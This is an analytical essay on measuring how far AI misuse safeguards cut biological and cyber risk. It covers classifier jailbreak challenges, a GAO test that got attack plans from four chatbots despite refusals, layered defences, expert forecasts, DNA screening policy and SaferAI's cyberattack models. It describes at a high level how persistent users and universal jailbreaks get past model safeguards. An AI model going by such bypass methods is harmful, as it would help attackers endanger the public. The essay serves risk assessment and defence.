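A public demonstration in February 2025 suggests that real attempts are far from independent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the research, reports that 339 people made more than 300,000 chat interactions over about 3,700 hours, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. That is about 885 interactions per person, or 110 per question. If each had carried an independent 5 percent chance of success, about 97 percent of the participants would have cleared all eight questions. All 339 passed the first question, but only four passed the last. (The comparison is rough. A few people may have made most of the attempts, and many interactions were probably follow-ups to earlier ones.)

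The simple calculation probably overestimates the chance that an ordinary user who keeps trying will get through, but it may underestimate what happens after somebody succeeds. One of those four had found a universal jailbreak, which can be shared. For everyone who has it, the block rate may fall close to zero until the company fixes the problem. Unlike real attackers, participants in the demonstration faced no fixes while it ran, and Anthropic gave them an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough.

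The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether persistent users could get past AI safeguards. In spring 2026 its staff covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and released in November, the safeguards on all four platforms responded, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO still got a feasible plan from every platform in under 12 hours. Two plans involved explosives and two involved the electricity grid. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

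A log of those sessions would count every refusal as a successful block, even though the tester eventually succeeded all four times. This is good evidence that a safeguard can refuse requests without preventing much harm. The sessions didn't test the weapons classifiers, which don't cover explosives or the grid, and four successes don't give a failure rate. GAO also found that the information wasn't new, though the platforms assembled in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

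### Who the attackers are and what they gain

Volunteers and professional testers may not resemble the people who would do the most harm. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that the people involved ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists, and that unnamed actors had sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons. The report covers only the cases Anthropic caught, and the company warns in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

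Suppose 100 people ask for help. Ninety-five are amateurs, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster if they get it, and five are experts, each with a 10 percent chance. A classifier that stops every amateur and no expert has a block rate of 95 percent, but it reduces the expected number of disasters by only 16 percent, from 0.595 to 0.5.

However, experts may need AI least, so much of the danger they pose would exist without it. If the experts could have done nearly as well alone, the classifier would have removed most of the risk that AI adds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 supports the concern about novices. Anthropic judged that the underlying model had reached the company's threshold for helping novices make known weapons, but not its threshold for replacing rare experts.

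A company can make harmful requests harder to disguise by blocking a whole subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, which hindered legitimate biologists. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut those blocks by about 85 percent in August but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos, the same model without some of Fable's restrictions. Preventing harm then depends partly on how well the company vets those organisations, which a block rate doesn't measure.

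A block rate also applies only to traffic that passes through the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to want a weapon, so the gap may have done no harm. But testing the classifier itself would not have revealed the gap.

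People dispute how much the answers that get through would help anyone. Biosecurity experts gave the New York Times transcripts in which chatbots described how to obtain and spread dangerous agents, and Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* includes the companies' response that the tools don't provide enough information to cause real-world harm. Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under another. They still found the variation worrying, because attackers could look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

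If building a weapon takes many steps, a fairly weak safeguard might prevent a lot of harm. Sharma and colleagues' best tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assumed a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If partial answers were worthless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Their own model, in which partial answers have some value, still suggests that safeguards could cut the help a novice gets by several orders of magnitude. They call the model illustrative, and it treats the steps as independent. That assumption would fail with a universal jailbreak, because a method that works at one step would probably work at the next.

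### Turning testers' hours into risk

Forecasters have estimated the effect of safeguards on pandemic risk directly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building an estimate from test results. The method starts with the hours testers need to get harmful requests answered, adds the time an attacker would lose to bans, and estimates how many would-be attackers are willing to spend that long. It then multiplies attempts, chance of success and damage, as in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, except that the chance of success depends on how much time people will invest.

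Suppose a novice who works for 200 hours with an unguarded model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one who gives up sooner has none. Suppose also that half of would-be attackers would put in the 200 hours, and that safeguards add 300 hours of work. If only 10 percent of would-be attackers would work the full 500 hours, the safeguards prevent 80 percent of the harm. If 40 percent would, they prevent only 20 percent.

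Testing can produce the 300-hour figure, but it can't show how long attackers would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues would estimate that from expert judgement, and they describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. I still think the model is much better than a block rate alone, because it shows which missing number matters.

The model can also be used to estimate how much fast repairs help. In one simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak completely disables the safeguards. The risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attackers still need time to do the rest of the work. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month stays below the limit. Fast repairs wouldn't work for harms that need only a few requests.

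The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the time expert testers needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

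A 40-fold increase is impressive, but several hours is short compared with the time a weapons project would take. Clymer and colleagues count a novice's effort as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. A novice would presumably need much longer than AISI's experts to find a jailbreak, unless they could get one from someone else.

### Layers that fail together

Because every safeguard has gaps, developers use several, and each can catch some of what the others miss. This strategy is known as defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues describe layers in training, in the product and in monitoring after release, with society's ability to resist and recover from harm as a last layer.

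A new layer adds less protection if it misses the same attempts as the existing ones. In the earlier example, two layers that each stopped 90 percent of attempts let only 1 percent through if they failed independently. If 5 percent of attempts have some feature that defeats both layers, at least 5 percent will get through, and about 5.3 percent will if the remaining failures are independent. The second layer then cuts failures roughly in half instead of by nine tenths. A third layer with the same weakness would still let that 5 percent through.

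Some classifier research measures how much a second safeguard adds to the first. When Sharma and colleagues replayed the human testers' attempts, the classifier on requests cut the success rate from 14 percent to 2 percent. Adding the classifier on answers cut it to 0.5 percent, so the second classifier stopped three quarters of what the first had missed. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges and found that two classifiers of the same type tended to agree with each other more than a classifier agreed with a probe. Combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, and used less computing power. This suggests that developers should combine layers that work in different ways. The evidence comes from saved attempts, though, and an attacker who knew about both layers could look for something that beats them together.

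A two-stage system gives less protection than two independent barriers because the full classifier never sees an exchange that the probe doesn't flag. If each stage independently caught 90 percent of attacks and the system refused only when both flagged an exchange, it would stop 81 percent. Cunningham and colleagues address this by making the probe flag exchanges readily. It escalates about 110 exchanges for every one the system finally refuses.

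Safeguards trained into one model may also share causes of failure. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A mistake in how a company installs its safeguards can also defeat several at once. In the contractor gap, for example, the chats never went through the blocking classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found a smaller case during their human test, when a flaw in the surrounding software made one report look like a universal jailbreak even though the classifier had flagged the content.

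These studies cover a few methods, mostly from one company. They are enough to reject multiplying failure rates as if the layers failed independently, but not to give a general figure for how often AI safeguards fail together.

### Open-weight models

Even perfect classifiers protect only the models they run on. Protection already varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so some blocked users could switch to a less guarded chatbot. Others could use an open-weight model, whose developer can't monitor them, close their account or install a fix.

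In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and found that the gap had been shrinking. Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers in May 2025, so on that estimate, open-weight models of similar general ability had probably appeared by mid-2026. Those models may be less helpful with weapons, because developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this one of the more promising protections, but judge the technical safeguards for open-weight models immature overall.

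A classifier could lose much of its benefit if people it blocks switch to open-weight models. If classifiers stop 95 percent of the harm people would do with one company's models, but 40 percent of that harm happens anyway through open-weight models, the reduction falls to 57 percent. Nobody has measured the actual share that happens anyway, which is probably higher for determined attackers than for casual ones.

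A classifier on a closed model may mainly delay the most determined attackers, perhaps by less than a year. That delay can be very useful if people use it to make an attack less damaging or harder to carry out. Clymer and colleagues' model can include such measures, which would work whichever AI model the attacker had used.

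## A forecast that two safeguards would nearly cancel AI's added pandemic risk

Researchers can also ask experts how far a set of safeguards would lower a risk, rather than infer it from test results. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting studies on policy questions, did this for pandemics in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change if AI reached various levels of skill and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

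The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, the median forecast rose to 1.25 percent. When the experts also assumed two packages of safeguards, it fell to 0.4 percent.

In the first package, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, rules require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private, and developers protect those models against jailbreaks. This limits what people can learn from AI. The second package limits who can buy synthetic DNA and which sequences they can order. Major economies legally require companies that make DNA to order to check each order for dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. Almost every route to engineering a pandemic virus relies on synthetic genetic material, according to IFP, an American think tank. With both packages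 in place, the forecast risk also fell close to baseline in a milder scenario, where AI had enabled 10 percent of non-experts to make the virus.

### What share of the risk the safeguards remove

In the main scenario, AI raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points, from a baseline of 0.3 percent to 1.25 percent, and the safeguards lower it by 0.85 points, to 0.4 percent. They therefore remove about 89 percent of the risk that AI adds and 68 percent of the total risk. An advocate could quote either figure, but the remaining risk would still be a third higher than the baseline.

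The 89 percent figure also includes some reduction in risk that has nothing to do with AI, because DNA screening would hinder people who never use a chatbot. If screening alone cut the baseline from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, a world with AI and both packages, at 0.4 percent, would have twice the risk of a world with screening and no such AI. AI would still be adding 0.2 percentage points of risk, rather than the 0.1 implied by the original baseline.

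Both percentages come from group medians, which makes them only indicative. The expert in the middle of the group can be a different person for each question, so the change between medians may not match what any one expert believes. Three imaginary experts can reproduce FRI's medians exactly:

| | Baseline | With AI | With AI and safeguards | Added risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
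| Expert B | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 83% |
| Expert C | 1% | 5% | 3% | 50% |
| Calculated from the medians | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 89% |

None of the three experts thinks the safeguards would remove 89 percent of the added risk, and two think they would remove half. Averaging the forecasts instead of taking medians gives a reduction of 57 percent, because Expert C's high numbers then count for more.

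Real forecasters disagree even more widely than these three. In a later FRI survey on a similar question, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap.

### A model of one pathway

A quantitative risk model splits a pathway to harm into factors, estimates each one with its uncertainty, and combines the estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model, built for GovAI, of attacks in which one to five people engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Its six factors are the number of people with each level of training, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who could do so without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths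 if it does.

In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to synthesise influenza and also helps with planning an attack. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent. The risk rises by less because most of the newly capable people have less training, and the model assumes that they are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower medians, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

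These estimates are close to FRI's but confirm them only weakly. Righetti also co-wrote the FRI study and used its survey data in the model, and the two projects define an epidemic differently. The model estimates the risk before any new safeguards, so it can't confirm the 89 percent.

The model helps explain how two safeguards could nearly cancel AI's added risk. If an attacker must succeed at every step, cutting the success rate at any one step by 90 percent cuts the risk from that pathway by 90 percent. Experts Righetti interviewed thought no single technical barrier stops everyone today. On this view, AI is dangerous because it could weaken several barriers at once, and DNA screening would strengthen one of them again.

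FRI asked how likely a catastrophe is but not how large it would be. Righetti's model includes a further scenario in which AI or another technology also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Much of the expected death toll comes from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. A package of safeguards could therefore prevent most epidemics but a much smaller share of expected deaths, if the people it failed to stop were the ones capable of the worst attacks.

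### How the forecasters did on questions with answers

Nobody can check the main forecast by waiting because, at 0.3 percent a year, such an epidemic would happen about once every 330 years. But FRI's forecasters have made other predictions that can be compared with what happened.

One forecast was about when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared existing models with virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them in April 2025. The experts had also said that AI matching the team would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1.5 percent. Taken literally, their forecasts implied that the risk had already risen fivefold.

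*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the nonprofit Active Site that measured how much AI helps people in a laboratory, rather than how well it does on tests. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no scientific instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that biologists commonly use and that isn't known to cause disease.

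Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports another FRI panel's forecasts of these results. The panel had 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Its median forecasts were that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it, or about 21 and nine people.

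Knowledge of the subject didn't seem to improve the forecasts. The virologists' median forecasts were the least accurate, at 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without it, while the superforecasters' were 16 and 8 percent. The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain.

The trial is stronger evidence that the forecasters overestimated novices than that AI didn't help the novices. So few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold, a range that includes the forecast that AI would roughly double it. People with AI were ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,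 with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the errors mean for the safeguards

The forecasters predicted that AI would pass the virology test later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help novices. These errors affect different parts of the safeguards forecast, so they don't cancel out.

If capabilities arrive early, a safeguard that would have worked may come too late, as a screening law passed in 2030 would for an attack in 2028. If AI gives less practical help than experts think, safeguards have less added risk to remove. After learning the trial results, the second panel considered a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. Given that result, its median forecast for a large outbreak was 0.7 percent a year, up from 0.3. Safeguards that cancelled all of AI's contribution would then remove 0.4 percentage points, less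 than half of the 0.85 in the original study.

The percentage reduction could be wrong too. Like the classifiers, both packages would probably work best against people with little skill. If experts overestimate how dangerous AI makes those people, a larger share of the true risk comes from trained biologists, who can more easily pass as legitimate customers for DNA. The safeguards would then remove a smaller percentage of it than the forecast suggests.

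The trial results changed the panel's view of the overall risk only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. (This question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so it differs slightly from the one FRI asked in 2025.) Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. Better forecasters gave somewhat lower estimates, but predicting a laboratory trial well is limited evidence that they can predict epidemics.

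None of these results tests the predicted fall from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. The experts who predicted it had to judge how well the safeguards would work, who would get around them, and what those people would manage to do. Experts who badly misjudged eight weeks of laboratory work could easily be far off here too, in either direction.

### Newer models

The trial's results apply to models from mid-2025, and there is reason to think later ones help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models had often given wrong advice. For example, they recommended the wrong DNA fragments, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Bad advice therefore held novices back as well as poor manual skills, and bad advice is becoming less of a problem.

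*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't count on inexperience to keep people safe. In paper exercises that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates also did significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, though even their best plans weren't fully workable.

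Better advice doesn't guarantee better results in the lab, and a repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would be much stronger evidence. The second FRI panel predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 one. Those figures are far below the 50 percent in FRI's main scenario, although that scenario involved influenza and had no eight-week limit. But AI has already exceeded expectations once in this field. Evidence in the field also goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 meeting where one participant pointed out that policy that year relied on research published in 2024 about models built in 2022.

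### Whether the safeguards are in place

The 0.4 percent forecast assumes that both packages exist. The first does not exist in late 2026, because developers still publish capable open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of how far these models lag behind closed ones implies that some had reached o3's general level by about spring 2026. Closed models do have protection against jailbreaks, but it is imperfect.

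FRI's 0.4 percent forecast assumes both packages are in place. If each package cut the total risk by the same proportion, each would cut it by 43 percent, since 1.25 × 0.57 × 0.57 is about 0.4. With only one package, the risk would then be about 0.71 percent, and AI's added risk would fall by 57 percent instead of 89. The true split between the packages could be very different, and if one of them only half worked, the reduction would be somewhere in between.

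DNA screening is closer to being in place. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems with simulated attacks. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

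This policy improves on rules that relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but it isn't the universal legal requirement that the experts assumed. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. The people most likely to misuse DNA presumably don't need a federal grant, so the policy may cover a much larger share of orders than of risk. Suppliers that also serve federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. A later administration could also revise the policy.

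Legislation could close much of this gap. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed a letter calling for a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI reported in November that bills were still pending in both chambers of Congress.

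FRI's forecast also assumes that other major economies have screening laws. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That is plausible, particularly since a few companies and countries dominate the supply of complex genes, according to IFP. This gives the concentration assumption some support, because a few well-placed laws could cover most of the trade.

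How much harm screening would prevent depends on whether buyers know which suppliers screen. IFP estimates that roughly 80 percent of suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. If 80 percent screened perfectly, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would get through one time in five, but a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would get through every time. Supporters of screening therefore want to keep buyers unsure of which suppliers screen. Repeated tests have shown that a determined person can currently obtain hazardous sequences from suppliers that screen badly or not at all.

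Some critics also doubt that screening orders is enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, quotes several of them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considers the 50-nucleotide minimum a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but isn't sure NIST will get the money to do its part.

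Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that has long supported screening, shares some of these doubts. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that because of new laboratory techniques, screening gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard alone. They are working on ways to screen shorter pieces and are optimistic that these will succeed. But they warn that AI agents may already have made many current screening methods inadequate unless the methods' developers update them.

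This last problem connects the two packages, because Righetti's model includes the possibility that AI helps people get around DNA screening. Someone with an unguarded model could gain both the knowledge that the first package was supposed to withhold and a better chance of defeating the second. The equal split above treats the packages as independent. If losing the first also weakens the second, the remaining risk would be higher than 0.71 percent.

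## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and where their risk comes from

Righetti's model covers one pathway. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built nine such models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. It used them to estimate which parts of an attack account for the risk that AI adds. If the same part accounted for most of the added risk in all nine models, a safeguard aimed at that part could remove most of that risk.

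In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI's Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from the argument that the company frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only a source of risk. The amount of harm also depends on who the attackers are, whom they target and how they attack. A company that knows its model has crossed a threshold still can't tell how much risk its safeguards remove, or whether they are enough. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but 50 criminals have access to one and 5,000 to the other. Both would reach the same threshold, though the second would probably lead to far more harm.

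The criticism is sound, but SaferAI's own results show how hard it is to make the estimates that thresholds avoid.

### How the models work

The method borrows from risk assessment in the nuclear industry and has six steps. The first is to choose scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined types of attacker, target and attack, then picked nine combinations. They favoured attacks that had been common and kept only those where they expected AI to make a difference. The attackers range from an amateur, who tricks a small business into paying an invoice to the wrong account, to an elite government unit, which steals weapons designs. Two scenarios involve ransomware, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand payment, and two involve sabotage of electricity networks.

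The second step splits each scenario into four factors, which multiply to give the expected loss:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

This is the same calculation as in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, except that SaferAI estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes.

The researchers split the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods that divides attacks into 14 kinds of activity, or stages. For each attack, they left out the stages that couldn't make it fail. The attacker must succeed at every remaining stage, so they multiplied the probabilities of success at those stages.

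In the third step, the researchers estimated all these numbers for a world where AI gives attackers negligible help. They used crime statistics, security companies' data and past cases, and asked a specialist to review each model. To test the reviewing, they once falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a specialist, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers catch large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false numbers.

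The fourth step is to choose a measure of AI's hacking ability. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

In the fifth step, experts estimate what each factor would be if a particular task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which SaferAI had tried this on a single stage. Experts were told to assume that a criminal group had a 25 percent chance of creating working malware without AI. They thought the models of early 2025 would raise this to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent.

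A full model needs far more estimates. The model for ransomware attacks on small firms has ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed and revised their answers.

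This took so much work that SaferAI did it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, it told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human specialist then looked through the answers for implausible ones.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

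SaferAI ran each model at two levels of AI ability. The first was the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task. As of late 2026, OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so the first level is well out of date and the second is probably a better guide to current models.

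### No single factor drives the increase

AI at the October 2025 level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical stronger AI raised it considerably further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and put more trust in comparisons between and within the models.

None of the four factors was the main source of risk across the nine scenarios, and a factor that mattered a great deal in one often mattered little in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' explanation was that more attempts increase the risk of getting caught, and that criminals lack the infrastructure for many more. AI also did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers, or the reverse.

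Some stages of an attack contributed more to the risk than others. The report's summary lists three: getting into a system (initial access), running malicious code on it (execution), and doing the final damage, such as encrypting files (impact). The detailed results add two: moving to other computers on the network (lateral movement) and gaining higher permissions (privilege escalation). The risk is somewhat concentrated in these five of the 14 stages, but the pattern varies between scenarios. Initial access was among the most important stages in many scenarios, but in others the estimated chance of success at that stage fell when attackers had AI.

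These results are evidence against the idea that AI raises the risk of cyberattacks mainly through one channel, which one safeguard could close. The concentration assumption, which is about how much of the harm each pathway causes, could still be true. One kind of attack could cause most of the losses, and one factor could dominate within that kind of attack. SaferAI's models aren't enough to tell, because nobody knows what share of all cyber losses the nine scenarios cover. The models also can't show how often AI makes no difference, because the researchers left out scenarios where they expected it to make none.

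The strength of the evidence also varies by scenario. Email fraud showed the largest increase at the October 2025 level, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the scores meant to anchor these estimates had little relevance to them. The simulated experts reasoned, plausibly, that AI was already good at writing personalised messages and researching victims.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools of the time might mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues point to another cause, which is a side effect of the method. For quantities such as damage, they calculate an expert's average as follows:

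Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for a ransom runs from zero to $10 million, with $1 million most likely and an average of $2.33 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference keeps $1 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $500,000 and $2 million, which lowers the average to $1.08 million. The estimated damage falls by more than half, although the expert did not predict smaller ransoms.

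### Which factor gets the credit

Murray and colleagues divided the increase among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result among its contributors. The method is needed because the factors multiply. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers, multiplies both the attempts per attacker and the probability of success by 1.5, and multiplies the damage by 1.2, the expected loss becomes 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4 times as large.

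How much of that is due to the extra attackers depends on the order in which we count the increases. The doubling adds 1 if it comes first, taking the loss from 1 to 2, but adds 2.7 if it comes last, taking the loss from 2.7 to 5.4. Logarithms remove this problem by turning multiplication into addition, so each factor adds the same amount in any order. The natural logarithms of the four increases are 0.69, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, which sum to 1.69. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 41, 24, 24 and 11 percent.

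Halving any one of the four factors halves their product, from 5.4 times the baseline to 2.7. A safeguard that halves the damage therefore helps as much as one that halves the number of attackers, even though the number of attackers accounts for the largest share of the increase and damage for only 11 percent.

The shares matter more for a safeguard that can only cancel what AI has added to a factor. Cancelling the doubling of attackers also reduces the loss to 2.7 times the baseline, but cancelling the rise in damage reduces it only to 4.5 times. AI's added risk is 5.4 − 1 = 4.4 times the baseline, and the table shows how much of it each kind of safeguard removes.

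| Factor | Rise with AI | Share of the increase | Added risk removed by cancelling AI's effect | Added risk removed by halving the factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 2 times | 41% | 61% | 61% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.5 times | 24% | 41% | 61% |
| Probability of success | 1.5 times | 24% | 41% | 61% |
| Damage per success | 1.2 times | 11% | 20% | 61% |

(The percentages for cancelling AI's effect add up to more than 100 because each assumes that the other three factors stay raised.)

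Restrictions on an AI model mostly work by cancelling AI's effect, so the shares are a reasonable guide to where restrictions could help. But a company defending its own network also benefits from reducing risk below the baseline. Good backups, for example, might reduce the damage from ransomware by far more than AI has increased it. The company needs to know how far each safeguard can reduce a factor, and at what cost, which SaferAI's attribution doesn't measure.

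The shares also don't reflect how much AI increases the loss. They add up to 100 percent (ignoring minus signs) whether AI doubles the loss or multiplies it by 100, so their average across the nine scenarios would be a poor guide to what drives the total.

### Simulated experts and human ones

Eight of the nine models rely entirely on simulated experts, and SaferAI could compare their answers with those of human experts in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The two groups' probability estimates were similar, differing by about 6 percent on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

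Differences of this kind compound. If the simulated experts' estimates are 70 percent lower on two of the factors, the product of those factors is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, about an elevenfold gap. Part of the gap also comes from a minority of very high values in the human estimates, which pulled their average above the range containing the middle half of the results.

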